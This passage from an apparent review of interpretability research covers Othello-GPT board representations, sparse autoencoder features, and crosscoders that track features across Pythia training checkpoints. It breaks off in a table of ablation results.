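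The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though every training example rewarded the correct name. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exist to hedge, since the model was making fewer mistakes to hedge against. Part of the change may be an automatic result of copy suppression, because stronger name movers give these heads more copying to suppress.

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on sentences with wrong endings. Most of the damage was in the heads of the original circuit, and the name movers lost the ability to copy the right name. A few epochs of training on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms.

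## Board representations in Othello-GPT

The best-known result about Othello-GPT, like the work on GPT-2 small's naming circuit, used only final weights. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict moves in the board game Othello. They trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or any rules, and found that its activations tracked the state of every square. Other researchers soon corrected their account of how the model stores the board, also without using training checkpoints. Researchers still disagree about how much the model relies on a single representation of the board and how much on many local rules.

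### A model trained only on moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking the flips.

Othello-GPT had eight layers, about 25 million parameters, and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token, using about 112,000 championship games for one version and 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves for another. Learning strategy would not have helped the synthetic version predict moves, since every legal move was equally likely.

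The synthetic model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. The error rate was 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from training, but the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

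### Probing for the board

Legal moves alone don't show how a model chose them, so Li and colleagues trained probes that use the model's activations to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations. The nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, can also combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

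| Probe | Untrained network | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network helps to rule out the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself from traces of the moves. The untrained network's activations also carry such traces, yet the nonlinear probe did little better on them than the linear one. Training had evidently made the board much easier to recover. Because linear probes did badly even on the trained models, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

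### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses the board that the probes found, Li and colleagues changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. They chose a target board $B'$ that differed from the real one in one square, and repeatedly adjusted the activations $x$ at the latest move:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

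Here $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from the target board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers edited several layers in turn because later layers also use unedited information and could restore the original disc.

For a target board with nine legal moves, for example, the researchers compared those moves with the model's nine highest-scoring moves and counted both the missing moves and the wrong ones. Over 1,000 test positions, editing the model's activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

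This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The edits were chosen only to change the probe's output, without regard to the model's predicted moves. If the model did not use the information the probe reads, the edits would be unlikely to produce the right new set of moves. The model is also unlikely to be recalling memorized games, since no game in its training data could have reached the impossible boards. The edits do not show that the model relies only on its board representation.

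### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the finished model that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games and released. Their linear probe reached at most 75.0% accuracy when discs were labelled black or white, but 99.6% when each disc was labelled by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A nonlinear probe reached 98.7% with the black and white labels.

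The labels matter because a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour is then

$$c = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the model stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, a linear probe can read either but can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can. The linear probe's 75% is about what one would expect from recognising the empty squares, which make up slightly under half the board on average, and guessing the colour of the rest.

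The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at each layer, without repeated adjustment. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

The linear representation also made parts of the computation easier to trace. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares have been played, and after this step a probe can distinguish empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. The model's activations also contain a direction that represents discs that have just flipped. Subtracting this direction changed the predicted moves largely as expected, with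 an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

These results came from a better hypothesis about the same weights. Nanda and colleagues point out that people naturally think of the board in terms of black and white, but a model may not, because its task is the same whichever colour is to move. Checkpoints would probably not have revealed the mistake of probing for black and white. The original linear probe scored about 73% on an untrained network and at most 80% on the trained one, so someone who ran it throughout training might have concluded that the model never formed a linear representation of the board.

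Other models have shown similar results. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found linearly encoded information about the board even in a model with one layer and one attention head. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that linear probes on chess-playing models also work for "mine" and "theirs" but not for white and black. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features.

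In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with different rules, such as Othello and a version that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Within one of these mixed models, probe directions from one game could edit the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions.

### How much the moves give away

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how much of the board is obvious from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for the same released model. Garg trained classifiers without any access to its activations, using only whether someone had played on a square, who had done so and how long ago. These inputs describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The classifiers' accuracy is the floor, and a probe has to beat it to show that the model has worked out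 the flips. Garg then calculated what share of the remaining gap the probe closed:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The maximum is 1 because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | $U$, linear | $U$, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

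The linear probe for black and white scored about 0.75, which is worse than classifiers that ignored flips, so its score is not evidence of a board representation. Under the relative labels, the linear probe closed 92% of the gap. Even the nonlinear result for black and white looks less impressive than its raw score of 0.89 suggests. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, so better-trained probes might score higher, but classifiers that predicted likely flips would also raise the baseline.

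This is a stricter baseline than the untrained networks in the earlier papers. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were about 75% accurate on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for linear probes on one, which is below the 46% that Garg's classifiers would get by always giving the most common answer. A trained model could easily beat Nanda and colleagues' figures without representing the board.

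### Why checkpoints are unused

Under the deletion test, the claims about legal play, the linear code and the effects of editing do not depend on checkpoints. The researchers needed only finished models and an untrained one, which served as a control, as in sparse autoencoder research, and does not count as training history.

Some of the plots in *Emergent World Representations* show time within a game, though they are easy to mistake for training history. Li and colleagues asked "when" the model represents a square correctly, meaning when during a game, and grouped squares by how many moves had passed since their last change. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago. The researchers describe the decline for squares that changed long ago as forgetting, but it happens within a single game while the weights stay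 fixed. The plots are confusing partly because Li and colleagues adapted their format from a study of the game-playing system AlphaZero that plotted training time.

The word "checkpoint" can mislead here too. Garg and other researchers use it for the finished models that Li and colleagues released.

### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues noticed an exception when they compared the first layer at which their probes got every square right with the first layer at which the model's output weights gave every legal move. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the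 end.

Late in the game, the model may need less of the board, because most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the model's board representation still worked after move 30, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones.

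Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model computes even its board representation using many independent rules, each covering a small area. Roughly, one rule they found is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are full, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the error. The probes' readings for a square often switched back and forth between layers, as expected if the model was adding up many imperfect rules.

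Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the model chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move to a particular square legal. They found 610 neurons whose activity almost perfectly indicated whether any of a small group of these patterns was present. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered about 75% of the patterns, or 91% under a looser standard.

Ablating these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. Ablating them in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so the neurons there mostly suppress legal moves, perhaps to keep the probability evenly spread. Lin and colleagues call their report interim and do not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

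Readers who commented on the report questioned whether rules and an algorithm are truly distinct. A program that updates the board one move at a time might need 60 steps, but the model has eight layers. The model also can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers at the next. Any solution within these limits may look like many local checks, even if a short description could generate them all.

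Local rules could therefore compute a single, consistent board. Vafa and colleagues tested for this consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using pairs of different openings that led to the same board. They sampled continuations that the model accepted after one opening and checked whether it also accepted them after the other, counting a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%. The model trained on synthetic games passed for 98% of boards, and the one trained on championship games passed for almost none.

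The test itself may explain part of the championship model's failure. Players who reach the same position through different openings can go on to play differently, so taking the opening into account can help a model predict human moves. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which they let each model play but replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones. The synthetic model still produced an entirely legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship model.

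These results also show the limits of probing. Nonlinear probes had recovered the state of about 91% of squares from the championship model, but the model's behaviour was far from consistent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a decodable state a world model in the weak sense. A world model in the strong sense must also be coherent, be used causally and generalise. The survey's example is an Othello model trained on enough random games.

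*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) provides more evidence for a single board. The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues rebuilt nearly the same directions by combining one vector for each square with one for each state, and still read the board with 99% accuracy.

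The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a higher share than in two control probes that used random codes or random boards. This suggests that the directions are related to one another, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model builds the board this way.

The main sceptical evidence comes from what models do after further training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets of randomly generated answers, then examined the models' answers for other games. If the models had learned to use the board generally, they should have given matching answers for games that reached the same position. On that measure, the transformer scored 0.703 after learning to predict moves and 0.708 without that training.

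In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to predict the full board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real one. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models recover only enough of the board to find the next move.

The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about the model that Li and colleagues released, because they come from different models whose top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning also tests how a model learns something new, and a model could use a board representation to predict moves without using it for other tasks.

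The evidence fits the view that the synthetic model uses many local rules to compute a consistent board, which strongly affects its moves. It doesn't support the stronger claim that every prediction depends on a complete and accurate board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly accepts that the model has a world model but also uses brittle heuristics. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The probes also become less accurate late in the game, so imperfect boards may partly explain the rise.

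### What checkpoints could help decide

No published study appears to have followed Othello-GPT across checkpoints. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the model is smaller than any of the original Pythia models and the training games are simple to generate.

Comparing checkpoints from training could show whether the model develops a board representation before it learns to play legally. Researchers could measure the share of predicted moves that are legal, the accuracy of a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs", and the effect of editing the board representation at each checkpoint. Garg's floor would stay the same throughout, since it depends only on the moves. The model might first learn a crude rule, such as choosing an empty square next to an occupied one, and begin to track colours later. If instead probe accuracy and the effect of editing both rose before legal play improved,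 that would support the idea that legal play depends on the board representation.

Checkpoints could also help explain the model's behavior in the endgame. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may compute the board less well late in the game because simpler circuits are enough, or that it may learn those circuits because the board is hard to compute. The first explanation would be more plausible if the simpler circuits worked before the board representation reached its final accuracy, and the second if they appeared only after the representation had stopped improving.

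It is also unclear why the championship model is so inconsistent. The cause could be that it learned from expert games, or that it had less than 1% as many games as the synthetic model. Testing the synthetic model at a checkpoint where it had seen only 112,000 games would give an early indication of whether the number of games matters. Training a new model on 112,000 random games would be a better test, because the championship model may have seen each of its games many times.

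One commenter on Lin and colleagues' report suggested looking for grokking, in case a narrower network trained on less data moved from local rules to a cleaner algorithm. Checkpoints would be essential for seeing that change. They are less useful for deciding whether the finished model has one coherent board, which depends on how its final weights behave. The order in which the board representation and legal play appeared would not prove that the representation produced legal play. Retraining the model with that representation blocked might not settle the question either, because the model might store the same board in another form.

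## Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches a model's activations for features without being given labels. This is useful because nobody has a list of everything a language model might represent. With a probe, such as the one used to find the board inside Othello-GPT, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. The three papers that established the sparse autoencoder method used only finished models. Later critics found that it can produce plausible features from untrained networks and different features from different random seeds. Since 2025, researchers have also adapted it to follow features across checkpoints.

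### Why one neuron responds to many things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which complicates studying a network neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, but this does limited harm if each feature is rarely active, because two that overlap will seldom be active together.

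Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour the neuron that mixes two unrelated contexts. When the researchers trained models to keep very few neurons active at once, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

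### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder converts a list of activations $x$ into feature activations $f_i$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the original list:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than $x$ has numbers. Training minimises

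$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which favours reconstructing each input from only a few of them. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

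For a tiny example, let $x$ be (3, 4) and let the dictionary have three directions of length 1: $d_1$ = (1, 0), $d_2$ = (0, 1) and $d_3$ = (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, some of the possible reconstructions are:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| $f_1 = 3$, $f_2 = 4$ | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
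| $f_3 = 5$ | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3 = 4.95$ | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The penalty is smaller for one feature than for two, so it favours the simpler description. The last row also shows a side effect of the penalty, since the loss is lowest when the autoencoder slightly understates how active the feature is.

The autoencoder is trained separately from the language model, and the two training runs are easy to confuse. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and periodically reset features that had stopped responding to anything. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so copies of the autoencoder saved along the way would show only how the dictionary of features developed.

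### Features in finished models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of the 70-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. To score each feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

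On average, features from dictionaries twice the size of the residual stream scored much higher than neurons, random directions or the output of standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. Individual scores varied widely. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions, using the same naming task as the work on GPT-2 small. They patched in features one at a time from a sentence with a different answer, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence. They needed fewer patches to reach a given similarity than with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

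Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered weak as well as strong activations, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if people look only at the text that activates it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

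One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers fixed features like this one at a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretations of those features.

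Replacing the MLP's activations with this dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model. They applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

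Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's proposed description, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For four features chosen because they were easy to describe, strong activations nearly always matched the description. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than neurons. It was harder to measure whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

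The best-known evidence came from steering, in which researchers fix a feature at an artificial value and watch what the model writes. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code, including the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising this feature's value made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

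Steering is a good test of an interpretation because the researchers formed the interpretation from text where the feature was active, then intervened where it was not. But the experiments set the feature to several times its normal maximum, which never happens in ordinary use. They show that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

None of these papers' claims rely on checkpoints from earlier in training, so deleting those checkpoints would not change the claims. Pythia's checkpoints were already public when Cunningham and colleagues did their research, but they studied what the finished models represented.

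### Plausible features in untrained networks

In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible features from transformers with random weights. If those features look as interpretable as a trained model's, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

An autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word even in a network with random weights, because activations depend on the text as well as on the network. Each token still begins as a different list of numbers.

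Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement. The resulting dictionary had many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature". Other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone could provide.

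Their second reply concerns what features do. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. If a feature that responds to Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the match between its trigger and its effect can't simply be a property of the text. This argument is convincing for features that researchers have ablated or steered, but interpretability scores based only on what activates a feature remain open to Heap and colleagues' objection.

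A transformer with random weights is in the same state as any model at step 0, so comparing it with a finished model is the simplest use of training history, with one point at each end of training and none between. The shuffled network differs slightly because its weights keep the sizes that training gave them. Comparing a finished model with an untrained one can't show when a feature formed, or whether a particular feature in the finished model was already there at the start. For that, researchers have to follow individual features across checkpoints.

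### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Following a feature is difficult because dictionaries are not fully reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. Biderman and colleagues (2026) treat this as a limit on using an autoencoder as a substitute for the model. A complete inventory of the model's features should not depend on the autoencoder's starting weights.

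Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers that differed only in their random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, so features were much more reproducible, though half had no match closer than 0.72. The Arabic feature's match had a correlation of 0.91. Both the transformer and the autoencoder were new in the second run, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the differences between the dictionaries.

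Some disagreement may come from autoencoders dividing the same material differently. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. If two autoencoders split a broad feature differently, both may describe the model accurately even though their lists of features don't match.

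That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher studying one finished model, but it causes trouble for anyone comparing checkpoints. If a feature appears in an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint but not in another trained on the next, the model may have lost the feature, or the second autoencoder may have split the activations into different features. *Learning to Read Out* gives this ambiguity as a reason to fit one dictionary to all the checkpoints.

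### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to compare layers and models. Two groups adapted it to checkpoints in 2025: Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. For activations $x^c$ from each checkpoint $c$ on the same token, the crosscoder computes

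$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x^c + b\Big) \qquad \hat{x}^c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c$$

where $\sigma$ turns off weak or negative features. All the checkpoints contribute to one shared list of feature activations $f$, but each has its own decoder. A feature therefore keeps the same number throughout training while its direction can change. If the feature does not exist at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty pushes its direction there towards zero length. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint then gives a rough record of its growth and decline.

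The two studies made different choices about how closely to follow training and what to measure:

| | Bayazit and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1B parameters each | Pythia 160M and 6.9B |
| Checkpoints per crosscoder | Two or three | 32 |
| How they chose them | Shifts in accuracy and activations | All 20 before step 10,000, then 12 more |
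| Features | 16,384 | Up to 98,304 (160M) and 32,768 (6.9B) |
| Tokens for training each crosscoder | 400 million | 800 million |
| Main measure | A feature's effect on grammar tasks | Length of a feature's direction |

### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. To see what changed inside the model, they trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

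To find the features that mattered for the task, they estimated each feature's indirect effect, meaning how far ablating it would shift the model's preference towards the wrong verb. They then introduced a measure called the relative indirect effect, which gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, for example, its scores would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are some of the features from Pythia:

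| What activates the feature | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word or word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The early model relied more on particular words and word endings, and the later one on grammatical categories. This shift continued after accuracy levelled off. Many of the 100 most important features mattered about equally at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one of those points.

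After 6 billion tokens of training, the multilingual model BLOOM had some features specific to a single language, such as one for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, its most important features for grammatical agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and much of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation.

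A dictionary for the finished Pythia model could include the feature for nouns formed from verbs, but researchers would need earlier checkpoints to see that this feature was unimportant when the model learned the task, or that the feature for "man" had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens.

The relative indirect effect does not show whether a feature helps or hurts. Dahiya and Blondin found that information about the repeated name first harmed Pythia's performance on the naming task and later improved it. A feature with equal and opposite effects at two checkpoints would get the same score at both, so researchers also have to look at the original effects. Bayazit and colleagues plotted these for the strongest features. They estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature. They acknowledge that their descriptions of features are partly subjective and that choosing different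 checkpoints could change the conclusions.

### Word statistics first, features later

With 32 checkpoints, Ge and colleagues could follow features more closely, and they found two main patterns. Some features were present in the random network at step 0, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various points afterwards. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

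This answers the problem Heap and colleagues raised more precisely. Random networks do have features, but in Pythia's middle layers, training mostly replaces them with new ones. In the first two layers of the 160-million-parameter model, most features existed before training. A plausible feature from an early layer is therefore weaker evidence of learning than one from a middle layer.

Features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that point was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. Later changes were gradual. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing could be off by several hundred steps.

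The loss falls quickly before most of these features form. To find out what the model is learning during this period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with statistics on how common each token is and how often each token follows another. The predictions soon matched both closely, and the loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach using these statistics alone. The researchers therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

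Further evidence comes from how much of the activation space the features use. If $d_i$ is a feature's direction at some checkpoint and $\hat{d}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's share of a dimension is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two equally strong features that point the same way score ½ each. The total score fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the original features being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

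The evidence for the statistical phase comes mostly from the model's predictions at successive checkpoints and doesn't depend on a crosscoder. The claim that few new features form during this phase does depend on one, and is harder to establish. Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from very early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret, and a crosscoder may miss structure that doesn't resemble a sparse set of directions.

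Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to reach full strength later, though the correlation was only 0.31. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. Yin and Steinhardt had found that Pythia's induction heads emerge at around step 1,000. Both findings could be right, because one induction head can copy any token, while features are often specific to particular tokens or contexts and may take longer to form.

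Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns developed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. The features with the largest effect on the answer changed during training. At each stage, ablating a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the task. A dictionary trained only on the final model would include only the features present at the end of training.

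### What a shared dictionary can miss

The single list of feature activations makes features comparable across checkpoints. But Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that because a crosscoder reads all its models at once, you can't tell which of them made a feature active. They used a crosscoder on a teacher model and its student, before and after the student learned from the teacher's scores on the student's own answers.

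They solved this by entering the same student's activations in both student positions, leaving the teacher's activations unchanged, and reading off the features. They repeated this for the other version of the student. In all three settings, the student gained no new features, and more than 98% of its frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%. In one setting, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often.

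This compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but crosscoders for pre-training have the same weakness. The length of a feature's direction indicates whether the feature is present at a checkpoint, but not which inputs would activate it there. Ge and colleagues partly addressed this by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error tended to be lower where the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

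*Learning to Read Out* raises a different problem, which affects dates based on a model's predictions. A model may represent something before it can express it, because it must also learn the readout, the matrix that turns its final activations into a score for every token. At step 1,000, Pythia's billion-parameter model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", but applying the finished model's readout to the same activations gives "are" the higher score.

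The paper tracks the readout by fitting a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints, rather than to activations. In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, which includes step 1,000. Bayazit and colleagues measured effects on word probabilities, so some features may have seemed to become important when the readout learned to use them. The directions that Ge and colleagues tracked come from a middle layer and do not depend on the readout, though their comparison with word statistics does.

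*Learning to Read Out* also includes a retraining experiment with 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, it developed sooner and closed the gap between what the model represented and what appeared in its output, with little effect on the final loss. Each version was trained only once, but the result shows that two models can reach about the same final loss while appearing to learn a skill at different times.

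### Whether a feature's history matters in the end

Most of this work uses checkpoints to learn how features develop. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) ask whether we can learn anything new about the finished model from that history. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 0 to step 143,000, and matched features between checkpoints by their activity. About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

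The researchers ablated all the persistent features in a finished model together, then did the same with a similar number of less persistent ones that were also active in a broad range of contexts. They also tested narrow features. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Ablated features | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
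| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

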